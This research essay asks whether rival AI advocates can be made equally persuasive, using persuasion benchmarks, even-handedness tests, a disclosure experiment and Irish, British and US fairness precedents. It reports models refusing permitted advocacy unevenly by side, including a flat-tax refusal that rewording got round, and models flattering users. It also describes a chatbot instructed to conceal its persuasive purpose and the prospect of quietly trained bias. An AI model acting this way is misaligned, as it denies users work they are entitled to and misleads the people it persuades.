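The town needs an outside standard because votes can't show how much of an advantage comes from good reasons. *DeliberationBench* takes its standard from earlier deliberative polls, whose participants could also question competing experts.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 policy proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Each participant rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models and rated the proposals again. About three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest formed the control group. The models were discussion partners with no side to argue, so the evidence doesn't come from a lone advocate or a pair of rivals.

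Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. This association was statistically significant for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), and it did not appear in the control group. It is a pattern across proposals, so it doesn't show that the chats and the polls moved opinion by the same amount.

The six models had similar effects on people's opinions, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of the conversation's quality. Models that researchers told to persuade differed much more in their effects. Perhaps the gaps between models matter mainly when the models are defending a side, though the studies also differ in other ways.

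The benchmark is attractive as a standard because people who disagree about a policy can still agree on a fair way of changing minds. Suppose a deliberative poll of residents began with 50% support for the road charge. If support rose to about 58%, the charge's advantage in debates between equal advocates would seem to come from good reasons. If support stayed at 50%, the organisers would have grounds to suspect that the advantage came from the slogan. Deliberative polls also don't aim for effect parity. Participants hear from both sides, and average opinion still often shifts substantially.

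The standard assumes that opinion in the polls changes because of reasons rather than group pressure. Sanders doubted this, and Siu's results only partly support it. The standard also assumes that the old polls are still relevant. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the facts had changed since the last poll, and they tested only Americans. They also acknowledge that deliberative polling comes from a Western liberal tradition that not everyone shares.

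An AI might also influence people better than a poll did, for example by supplying a fact missing from the briefing, yet score lower on the benchmark as a result. Movement in the same direction also doesn't prove that the process was similar, since flattery could produce the same average shift as evidence. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

A local dispute poses a more basic practical problem because no past poll exists. The town could hold one with a small sample of residents and use it to check the larger debate, but it would then already know what residents concluded after careful deliberation, and might reasonably question the need for AI advocates.

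### Each listener or the average?

The definitions so far treat the audience as a whole. Suppose advocate i wins 70% of drivers' votes and 30% of everyone else's, whichever side it argues. Before an audience that is half drivers, it wins 50% overall and has skill parity with its rival. If drivers make up 70% of the audience, it wins 58%. A test of two advocates is therefore valid only for audiences like the one that took part.

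Differences of this kind are realistic, since the AI's lead over human persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments also depended on what listeners already believed.

Requiring effect parity for each listener would be a mistake. Someone who has to drive to work has a strong reason to oppose the charge, and the parent of an asthmatic child has a strong reason to support it. To make both equally likely to vote either way, the organisers would have to send the driver a much better advocate for the charge and the parent a much better advocate against it. They could do this in private conversations, though not at a shared meeting, but it would cancel out each person's own reasons.

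Skill parity for each listener is a more reasonable aim. The result of the vote depends only on the total, but a resident who heard a weak case against the charge isn't compensated by a neighbour who heard a weak case for it, because each decided without hearing one side argued well.

*DeliberationBench* shows how an average can hide what happens to individuals. Average opinion moved in similar directions in the chats and the polls, but the spread of opinions did not change in similar directions.

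| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The polls brought people closer together, but the AI conversations apparently didn't. The increase in spread wasn't clearly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), and the change in the partisan gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which someone from the other party is less likely to do. An advocate with a fixed position is less free to agree with everyone, so a debate between two of them might have a different result.

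Organisers can estimate win rates only for groups, because each resident votes once and a single vote doesn't show how likely that person was to side with each advocate. To estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points in each of four groups, they would need about 400 votes in total before the advocates swap sides and another 400 afterwards. Someone would also have to choose the groups. Drivers are an obvious choice here, but there might be equally good reasons to include shopkeepers, tenants and night-shift workers.

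## Can AI advocates be made equally persuasive?

A town that wants equally persuasive advocates can choose them carefully, restrict what they do, rotate them between the two sides or warn residents about them. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these methods with two AI advocates before lay judges. The available evidence comes from studies in which people talked with a single advocate, and from tests in which one AI model graded another's writing.

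### The same model on both sides

The easiest method is to give both sides the same model. This achieves input parity as long as both sides also have the same instructions, documents, time and number of drafts. The number of drafts matters because an advocate that can choose the best of several has an advantage.

Two copies of one model are equally skilled, but the choice of model can still affect which side gains. Whoever chooses the model can pick one that suits their position.

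The organisers therefore need to know whether a model argues both sides equally well. Developers have published tests that partly answer this.

### How developers test even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts. Testers give a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. An AI grader then compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The grader separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

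The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. They include requests for arguments, persuasive essays, stories and jokes. In November 2025 the scores were:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic considers the top four about equal. The models also ran with different settings, and only some had standing instructions from their developers.

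Later Claude models scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that is equivalent to about 23 failures instead of 69. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of a position. Requests to convince are the part of the test closest to real advocacy, so the older model was apparently less even-handed in the kind of task a town would give it.

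In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gave three newer models an even-handedness score of 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also tested two of those models on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own. Graders from other companies passed 34 to 36 of the pairs, but with so few pairs, the margins of error extend down to 82%.

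OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
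- covering one side more than another
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions pulled the models furthest from neutrality.

This test is less useful for choosing an advocate. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only if the user hasn't asked for it, and whoever sets up an advocate does ask for it. A model could get a perfect score and still write a much better speech against the road charge than for it.

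### Why equal-looking text need not persuade equally

Paired Prompts comes closer, but its graders only read the arguments, and nobody measures how the arguments affect people. Anthropic notes that comparing only the length of two answers would miss cases where one used more persuasive language. Its grader looks at more than length, but graders can disagree about which differences matter. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded 250 of the prompts and passed some pairs that Claude had failed for being unequally clear and persuasive.

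Overall, the two AI graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The AI graders are consistent, but that doesn't show they can predict which answer would shift a resident's opinion further. Carro's 2025 study gives reason to doubt that they can, because an AI in that study gave higher marks to the arguments that lost more often.

Even a perfect grader of text would not account for what the audience already believes. The test also covers only one reply to one short request, while an advocate in a conversation has to answer objections.

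The score also doesn't show which of two models is more persuasive. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% and 94%, yet in the persuasion benchmark Claude moved people 6 points further than Grok on the minimum wage. Both models may treat the two sides alike while one model argues both sides better than the other. A high score therefore supports a debate between two copies of the same model, but not between two different models.

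A low score isn't always a fault either. The grader looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides, so when the evidence favours the charge, a model can raise its score by padding the case against it or leaving out some of the case for it.

### Refusals and the power of developers

AI advocates are most unequal when one won't argue its side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an example from the preparation of an experiment on warnings. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". In 5 of 10 trial runs, the model declined to campaign for a tax policy and offered a comparison of different approaches. When the researchers changed the wording to say that some lower-income people "may pay more tax", it argued the case in all 10 runs.

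If a refusal has no effect on a listener, refusing half the time halves an advocate's average effect. In a single public debate, one refusal could leave a side with no case. The flat-tax example also shows that the outcome can depend on whether someone on the refused side knows how to reword a request.

The Stochastic Parrot reports that GPT-6 Luna, when repeatedly asked for an email to a neighbour, refused to write the Republican version 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once. If the model treated both alike, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time. But this is one pair of requests, and a different email might have produced the opposite pattern.

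Overall refusal rates are low. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political requests in Anthropic's test, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Among the models tested in 2025, Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. But an overall rate doesn't show whether a model refuses one side more than the other. A 2.1% rate on 2,700 requests is about 57 refusals, which could be spread evenly or all fall on one party. The even-handedness score has the same weakness, since a model that fails 5% of pairs might favour the left in half of those failures or in all of them.

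Developers also make these choices on purpose. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for "most viewpoints", which leaves the company to decide which viewpoints don't qualify. It has also trained models to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". A town that asks such a model to win votes is asking for something close to what Anthropic trained it to avoid. Customers who build their own services on Claude can configure it differently, within the company's usage policy. Outside pressure may also influence developers' choices. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic highlighted its neutrality while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

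This power may matter most on local questions. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations on its Claude.ai service touched on politics on Election Day. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and ballot measures. A road charge is this kind of question, with little national coverage and no party label to guide people.

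The town can see when a model refuses to argue a side. But a developer could also train a model to argue one side slightly less well, and the town would need a very large experiment to detect that.

### Caps on length, speed and claims

Limiting how much each side can write promotes input parity, and it has the best experimental support of any method. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters.

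The limits applied to each message, though, not to the whole conversation. The restricted AI averaged 6.4 exchanges with each person at 55 words per message, or about 350 words in total. The debaters averaged 4.7 exchanges at 59 words per message, or about 280 words. A town that wanted its advocates to write equal amounts would have to cap the total as well.

It's also uncertain whether word caps would equalise two AI advocates. A cap removes the advantage of writing more, which matters a lot between an AI and a person. But two AI models can both write more than anyone wants to read, so any difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from something else, such as which arguments they choose. That choice may matter more when each has only 50 words.

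Word limits can also favour one position. Opponents of a charge can call it "another tax on commuters" in four words, while supporters need several sentences to explain how it would shorten bus journeys. A tight limit on both sides would increase the opponents' side advantage.

Limiting the number of claims also requires someone to count them. "Traffic fell by a fifth in the first year, and buses ran faster" could be one claim, two or three. An advocate would learn to pack several facts into whatever the organisers counted as one. Any effective cap also works by making the stronger advocate worse, so residents hear less information from both sides.

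### Accuracy rules

Requiring both advocates to be accurate is meant to make the outcome depend only on the case, not to make the sides equally persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, which tested one advocate at a time, telling the AI to be accurate mainly weakened the arguments for the theories. The rule is supposed to have that effect when one side depends on false claims.

The rule also gives power to whoever checks the claims. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and the organisers disqualify any advocate with a rejected claim. An honest advocate that makes 12 claims has a 31% chance of being disqualified (1 − 0.97^12), and one that makes 37 has a 68% chance. The organisers would do better to strike out only the rejected claims and let the advocate appeal.

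If the checker's mistakes favor one side, an accuracy rule handicaps the other. Lin's team found that the AI advocates for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries. An accuracy rule would have restricted those advocates more, and the candidates' supporters would want to know who had chosen the checker. The study's checks by professionals and by a mixed group of partisans are a good model for answering that concern.

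Much of the road-charge dispute would escape the rule anyway, because it covers neither misleading omissions nor disagreements about values.

### Matching and handicapping by rating

A town could match AI advocates of similar skill, as chess organisers match players of similar rating, or it could use handicaps, as golfers do. Matching aims at skill parity. Handicapping could aim at the same thing, or at effect parity if the handicap also cancelled the advantage that comes from the side being argued.

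In the contest formula, extra effort multiplies a side's odds, so the formula can be used to estimate how large a handicap would be. The two advocates in the earlier worked example were 91 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one odds of 10^(91/400), or 1.69, to 1. If speaking time counts as effort, the weaker advocate would need about 17 minutes for every 10 the stronger one gets to even the odds. Nobody has tested whether time works this way, and extra time would help only an advocate that had more to say.

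The rating would be rough. With 100 votes before the swap and 100 after it, the margin of error on the 91 points is about 50, so the right allowance could be anything from 13 to 23 minutes. Reducing the margin to 20 points would take nearly 1,300 votes in total.

Even a precise rating might not apply to the road charge. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues. A handicap based on the average would have been far too small for one issue and too large for another. Ratings also change with the instructions, as they did for GPT-5. If a low rating brings more speaking time, a campaign has a reason to have its advocate tested with poor instructions and then write better ones for the debate.

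### Swapping sides across groups

Having the advocates swap sides removes most of the effect of skill without measuring it. The town divides residents at random into two groups. One group hears advocate i argue for the charge and j against it, and the other hears j argue for it and i against it. The organisers then add up both groups' votes.

In the worked example, the charge gets 70% in one group and 45% in the other. The combined result is 57.5%, close to the 58% it would get with equally skilled advocates. A skill gap shifts the two groups in opposite directions, so most of its effect cancels out.

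The cancellation is less complete when the skill gap is large. With a gap of 400 Elo points, the charge would get 93% in one group and 12% in the other, or 53% overall. The result is closer than it would be between equally skilled advocates, but the same side still wins. The formula gives the same winner for any skill gap, provided that each advocate is equally skilled on both sides and the groups are alike.

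Each resident would still hear a mismatched debate, and someone in the 12% group has heard a poor case for the charge. The method therefore balances the advocates' skill across the total vote but not for each listener. The organisers also have to keep the groups apart until they vote. The difference between the groups would at least be public, so residents could see from a gap of 70% to 45% how much the choice of advocate had mattered.

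Swapping sides can't remove a leaning that both models share. Using more models would help if their leanings differed. Four models from four developers make 12 pairings, counting each side assignment separately, and no single company's choices would decide the result. But with 100 residents, each pairing would have only eight or nine listeners.

### Warning people about the advocate's purpose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one advocate at a time to see whether such a notice reduces persuasion and whether a fuller warning reduces it more.

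The researchers recruited 1,500 British adults and assigned each of them one of 60 policy stances from Hackenburg's 2025 study. They picked stances on which AI had been relatively persuasive, including at least one that leaned Conservative and one that leaned Labour in each of 15 policy areas. Each participant rated the policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with GPT-5.6-terra and rated the policy again. The chatbot followed the facts-and-evidence instruction from 2025, which included hiding its goal. Participants learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

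Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice differed. One group of 509 people saw no notice. Another 494 saw a card with the official European "AI generated" label, which they had to keep on screen for at least ten seconds, and then a banner throughout the chat. The remaining 497 saw the same card with added text that said the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted the main part of its instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose.

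| Notice | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

These figures are before-and-after changes, because no group had an unrelated conversation for comparison. The label made almost no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points either way. Almost everyone remembered seeing the label, but 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they had been talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from it.

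The fuller warning roughly halved the effect, reducing it by an estimated 6.8 points compared with the label alone (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the warning reported arguing back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though not noticeably angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0), so leaving early doesn't explain the result. In real life, some people would see the warning and close the window.

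#### Would a warning weaken both sides equally?

A warning that halves every advocate's effect would also halve the gap between them. If the charge's advocate moves people 12 points and its rival moves them 8, the warning would reduce those effects to 6 and 4, and the gap from 4 points to 2. A warning that instead took 6 points off each would leave effects of 6 and 2. The gap would still be 4 points, but the stronger advocate would have three times its rival's effect instead of one and a half times.

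The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The warning reduced persuasion by 7.6 points on the more persuadable half of the issues and by 6.2 on the other half. If the loss grows with the effect, it should be larger on the more persuadable issues, as it was, but the 1.4-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

The estimated effect of the warning was negative for all 60 stances, with a reduction of at least 2 points for each. This is only limited evidence that the warning affects every position equally, because about eight people per group discussed each stance and the statistical model therefore pulled the separate estimates strongly towards the average. The chatbot also argued only in favour of each stance, so the experiment did not test opposing advocates on the same question.

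A warning may add little in a debate, because residents who watch one AI argue for the charge and another argue against it can see that each is trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure had little effect when the intention to persuade was already obvious.

The warning would matter more in private conversations before the meeting, where it could create inequality. If only one campaign disclosed its purpose, it would lose almost 7 points, more than the AI's lead over elite debaters. Article 50 requires only the label. European rules on political advertising require more, including the sponsor's name, but don't cover chatbots. The fuller warning would therefore be voluntary, and a campaign that gave it would lose goodwill as well.

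Even a compulsory warning depends on campaigns disclosing their instructions truthfully, which is why the researchers want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Some instructions also look worse than others. Part of the reduction in persuasion may have come from learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, and an advocate without such orders might lose less of its influence. The experiment tested all the disclosures together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The effect could also wear off as people get used to such notices.

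### The cost of certification

A town might prefer an independent body to certify that two advocates are equally persuasive. That body could have each advocate try to persuade a sample of people and check that the results don't differ significantly, but a small test can easily miss a large gap. If attitudes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumption) and each advocate talks to 100 people, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points, so two advocates 4 points apart would usually pass.

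A proper certificate has to show that the gap is smaller than some tolerance. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. At the 5% level, with an 80% chance of success when the advocates really are equal, the number of people needed is:

People per advocate = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / tolerance²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of success. With a standard deviation of 20 and a tolerance of 1 point, this gives 2 × 400 × 8.57, or about 6,900 people per advocate. The number falls quickly if the town accepts a larger gap:

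| Largest gap the certificate allows (points) | People per advocate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 270 |
| 3.7 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 6,900 |

The disclosure experiment provides a check on these figures. It used about 500 people per group to rule out an effect of 3.7 points. Its researchers expected a larger standard deviation (24.5), but they also expected people's opening ratings to explain 45% of the variation in their final ones. With both assumptions, the formula gives about 5,700 people per advocate for a tolerance of 1 point.

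The calculation optimistically assumes that the advocates are equally persuasive. If they actually differ by half a point, showing that the gap is below 1 point would take almost 20,000 people per advocate.

This covers only one side of one issue. An advocate may be better at attacking the charge than at defending it, so a full certificate requires testing both advocates on both sides, which takes about 27,000 people. Hackenburg's 2025 study had 76,977 participants, enough to certify two advocates on only two issues. Separate certificates for drivers and non-drivers would double the required number of people again.

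The certificate would also expire quickly, because an update to either model or a change in its instructions could invalidate it.

Testing the advocates against each other would be cheaper and more relevant. It takes about 3,400 people to show that each advocate wins between 47.5% and 52.5% of the votes, averaged over arguing both sides. But an edge within that range can still decide a large vote. The town may also be unable to spare 3,400 people, because participants must be similar to the residents who will vote, and anyone who takes part will already have heard the arguments before the real debate.

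## Have public institutions kept rival advocates equal?

Courts, broadcasters and election regulators have long tried to keep human advocates equal before juries and voters. They could not copy a good speaker, so they mostly equalised what they could count, such as money and time. Ireland, which can change its constitution only by referendum, has gone unusually far to keep advocates equal.

### Public money and airtime in Ireland

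In 1995 the Irish parliament voted £500,000 for a campaign in favour of legalising divorce. Patricia McKenna, a member of the European Parliament, challenged the spending in court, and a week before the referendum the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not spend public money on one side. According to the *Sixth Progress Report* (2001) of parliament's All-Party Oireachtas Committee on the Constitution, the majority thought the spending infringed equality between citizens, and one judge wrote that the government had not "held the scales equally". Ministers could still campaign, give interviews and use their official cars. The ruling therefore required input parity only for public money.

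Divorce passed by about 9,000 votes out of 1.6 million. An opponent, Des Hanafin, asked the courts to annul the result because part of the unlawful campaign had already run, but they refused. One judge did not accept that the campaign had any "ascertainable or measurable influence" on voters, according to The Irish Times' *Evidence of effect on voters "speculative"*. The result would have been reversed if about 4,600 people, fewer than 3 in every 1,000 voters, had changed sides. No poll could have detected a shift that small, so although the judges could stop unequal spending, they couldn't tell afterwards whether it had decided the vote.

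The same referendum led to a case about airtime. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, gave free slots to five political parties, all of which supported divorce, and to campaign groups on both sides. The Yes side got 40 minutes and the No side 10. Anthony Coughlan challenged the arrangement and won in the High Court in 1998. The Supreme Court of Ireland upheld the decision in *Coughlan v. Broadcasting Complaints Commission* (2000).

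These slots made up just over 2% of RTÉ's referendum coverage, and Coughlan accepted that the rest was roughly balanced. If each side had exactly half of the rest, the Yes side had about 50.6% of the total airtime. But nobody could interrupt or answer a speaker in the free slots, so a minute there may have helped a side more than a minute of debate.

The judges disagreed about what equality required. Susan Denham wrote that "Mathematical equality is not a requirement of constitutional fairness and equality", so unequal party broadcasts might be fair if the parties took different sides. Donal Barrington thought RTÉ owed equal treatment to parties, not to the two answers. In a passage quoted by the IIEA, a Dublin think tank, he warned against neutralising political leaders "in favour of committed amateurs". His warning is partly about skill, because equal minutes can shift time from experienced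 politicians to people who use it less well.

The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that after the High Court ruling, RTÉ gave neither side free airtime in the two referendums of 1998. This was also input parity, since both sides got zero minutes. Broadcasters later timed the two sides with stopwatches, even in ordinary news coverage. A parliamentary committee called this unreal and impractical, and the regulator's code does not require "absolute equality of airtime", according to The Irish Times' *Broadcasters may not abandon stopwatches just yet*. Editors may have kept the stopwatch because they could defend a number in court more easily than a judgment about fairness.

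### A public body that argued both sides

The *Referendum Act, 1998* created a Referendum Commission, chaired by a judge, to explain each proposal and set out the arguments for and against it. The commission invited submissions from the public and wrote both cases itself. For the referendum on the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty, it paid for television advertisements in which actors presented the two sides.

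This came closer than anything else described here to making the two sides equally skilled. One neutral body prepared both scripts and hired the performers, so neither side could gain from having better speakers. Using two copies of an AI model as the advocates would have a similar effect.

The commission had £5.5 million for the two referendums of 1998. Of the people who read its material, 62% rated it highly for balance and fairness, but few people read it. 51% of people said its booklet on the Northern Ireland Agreement had reached them, and only 19% read it fully.

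Critics complained that the commission gave the arguments of tiny groups the same weight as those of larger groups. The commission replied that its job was to balance the Yes and No viewpoints, not the groups behind them, and that it couldn't know in advance how many voters would agree with each.

### Why Ireland removed the duty

In December 2001 the Irish government abolished the duty to present both cases. In the debate recorded in Seanad Éireann's *Referendum Bill, 2001* (2001), the minister said the "almost sterilised format" had not encouraged discussion and could make unequal arguments look equal. He was following the All-Party Committee, which had complained a month earlier that two lists of arguments gave voters no way to judge how much each argument mattered. The committee also wanted parties and interest groups to lead the debate.

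Opposition members suspected another motive. Voters had rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty that June, and the government planned to hold a second vote on it and a referendum on abortion. It took the bill through both houses in one day, at the end of the session. Coughlan, who opposed the treaty, wrote in *The Jordan petition on Ireland's referendum act* that Brian Lenihan, the committee's chairman, had told him, "We will fix that Stalinist body". Coughlan's recollection is partisan and weak evidence by itself.

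Complaints about the format predated the Nice defeat, however. Senators had debated the problem in 1999, after voters spoiled more than 100,000 ballots in a referendum on local government, and several opposition speakers in 2001 agreed that the lists worked badly. Dissatisfaction with the format is therefore a good explanation for why the duty ended. But the committee had also recommended equal public funding for the two campaigns, which the government left out, citing legal and practical difficulties. In Dáil Éireann's *Referendum Bill, 2001* (2001), the minister confirmed that private spending on referendums had no limit. The coming referendums probably explain the hurry, and may explain why the government did not replace the lists with equal funding.

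Two balanced lists could also have favoured one side. In a poll after the Amsterdam referendum, 36% of No voters gave a lack of information, or something similar, as their reason for voting No. Opponents of the treaty had used the slogan "If you don't know, vote no!" If confused voters tend to choose the status quo, a presentation that confuses everyone equally gives the No side an advantage. The poll doesn't show whether the commission's lists added to the confusion or reduced it.

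The committee disagreed about what equal funding should mean. Most of the members who examined the question preferred to give half the money to parties in proportion to their seats and to split the other half equally between Yes and No groups outside parliament. If parties with 90% of the seats supported a proposal, the Yes side would get 45% of the total through the parties and 25% through the groups, or 70% altogether. A minority wanted each side to get half. The majority conceded that their plan would need a constitutional amendment, so the final recommendation was an equal split.

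### Equal lead campaigns in Britain

British law gives the lead campaign on each side of a referendum the same spending limit and public support, but it does not make other campaigners equal. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, each lead campaign could spend £7 million, according to the Electoral Commission, and received a grant of up to £600,000, broadcasts and a free mailing to voters. City AM's *Brexit* puts the cost of the grants at £1.2 million and the mailings at £25.4 million, so most of this money went on reaching voters and very little on improving the campaigns' arguments.

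The two lead campaigns reported spending about £6.8 million each. Most other campaigners could spend up to £700,000, but the larger parties had higher limits based on their share of the vote. In total, Remain campaigners spent £19.1 million and Leave campaigners £13.4 million, according to *EU referendum campaign groups' spending published by elections watchdog*. The government also spent about £9 million on a leaflet recommending Remain, which the McKenna ruling would have prevented in Ireland. Remain had 59% of the campaigners' spending but lost with 48% of the vote. A single referendum can't show how much the money mattered, because Remain might have done worse without it.

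A limit on each campaigner also gives a side a reason to create more campaigners. Ten groups with £700,000 each can spend £7 million, as much as a lead campaign. Britain Stronger in Europe, the lead campaign for Remain, alleged that 13 Leave groups had tried to register as part of a plan to get round the limits. The Electoral Commission had rejected the groups on technical grounds. It later found that Vote Leave, the lead campaign for Leave, had exceeded its £7 million limit by almost £500,000, and fined it £61,000, according to DW's *Brexit 'Vote Leave' campaign fined and referred to police* (2019).

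The commission told a committee of the UK Parliament that it regulated spending, not the nature of the campaigning, and that truth in campaigning was clearly not its concern. Its rules also did not cover the skill of the advocates.

### The American fairness doctrine

From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, required stations to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. This fairness doctrine guaranteed access for a point of view, but not equal time. Stations could largely choose the speakers and the format, so a station could comply by inviting a dull speaker for one side, as long as the choice looked reasonable.

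When the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), it quoted John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. An AI advocate assigned to a side doesn't meet that standard, however skilled it is.

The FCC stopped enforcing the fairness doctrine in 1987. It argued that audiences had many more sources to choose from, and that stations were avoiding controversy because any programme could bring a demand for a reply. If stations were doing that, the rule sometimes left everyone with less argument, as in the Irish airtime case. A separate law still requires stations that give or sell time to one election candidate to offer rivals an equal opportunity.

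### How much difference does a lawyer make?

Courts depend on rival advocates more than any other institution does, but they don't promise equally good ones. In European human rights law, the principle of equality of arms gives each side a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights applied it to the case of two campaigners whom McDonald's had sued for libel in England. They had largely defended themselves in a trial that lasted 313 court days. The judges ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair, but that a state need not pay for total equality.

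American courts set a minimum standard for defence lawyers. A defendant who wants a new trial because of a bad lawyer normally has to show that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that better work would have had a reasonable chance of changing the result. A lawyer can meet this standard and still be much weaker than the prosecutor.

In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) measured how much lawyers who meet the legal standard can differ. In Philadelphia, a court clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. The assignment was close to random because it depended on the order of cases in a log book. The study covers 3,157 defendants between 1994 and 2005. Unlike the advocates in most AI persuasion experiments, these lawyers all faced an opponent.

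Many defendants changed lawyers after the assignment. At a later hearing, 59.2% of those assigned a public defender had one, as did 15.5% of the others. Defendants who switch may have unusual cases, so the researchers compared the groups as the clerk had first assigned them and then scaled up the difference:

Effect of a public defender = difference in outcomes / difference in representation

For example, 26.2% of defendants assigned private lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those assigned public defenders. Dividing this 6.7-point gap by the 43.7-point gap in representation gives an effect of about 15 points. The estimates in the table are adjusted for defendants' records, charges and other characteristics.

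| Outcome | Average for those assigned private lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21.3 points |

Public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The result for life sentences is the strongest. Before adjustment, the murder conviction rate was only 5 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance, as could the small difference in how often defendants were convicted of any charge.

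A large part of the effect could have come from outside the courtroom. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty much more often, but about as many were convicted of something. Many probably avoided a life sentence by pleading guilty to a lesser charge. Anderson and Heaton could not separate the effects of better negotiation, better argument at trial, and better decisions about which cases to take to trial.

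Preparation differed too. The public defenders worked in pairs, on salaries, with investigators. The private lawyers received a flat fee of $1,333 for preparation, or $2,000 if the case went to trial, so extra hours of preparation earned them nothing. The 20 lawyers and judges the researchers interviewed pointed to problems like these. The study therefore measures the combined effect of skill, resources and incentives, so it doesn't show how much better speaking alone would sway a jury.

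Anderson and Heaton also cite a study by David Abrams and Albert Yoon that comes closer to measuring individual skill, because it compares lawyers within one public defender's office in Nevada. Each extra year of a lawyer's experience shortened sentences by about 1.7%.

Philadelphia's rotation was fair in that it gave all these defendants the same chance of getting a public defender, but it left four out of five with lawyers who got worse results on average.

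### What changes when skill can be copied

All these institutions equalised money, time or access, but only the Irish commission tried to remove the influence of the advocates' skill. One practical reason is that a court can't transfer a barrister's talent to the other side, and forbidding the barrister to use it would silence a person. An organiser can avoid both problems by giving both sides the same AI model.

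However, the Philadelphia results suggest that giving both sides the same advocate would equalise only part of their strength. Investigators found evidence, and public defenders spent time earning their clients' trust. In the road-charge debate, two sides using copies of the same model would still be unequal if only one had a survey of local shops.

Two AI advocates could avoid one fault of the Irish lists by answering each other's arguments. The complaint about making unequal arguments look equal would remain, and might grow if a fluent model improved the weaker case. The All-Party Committee also noted that people judge an argument partly by who supports it, and AI advocates would remove that clue. Residents might learn more from hearing that the bus drivers' union backs the charge than from another well-written paragraph.

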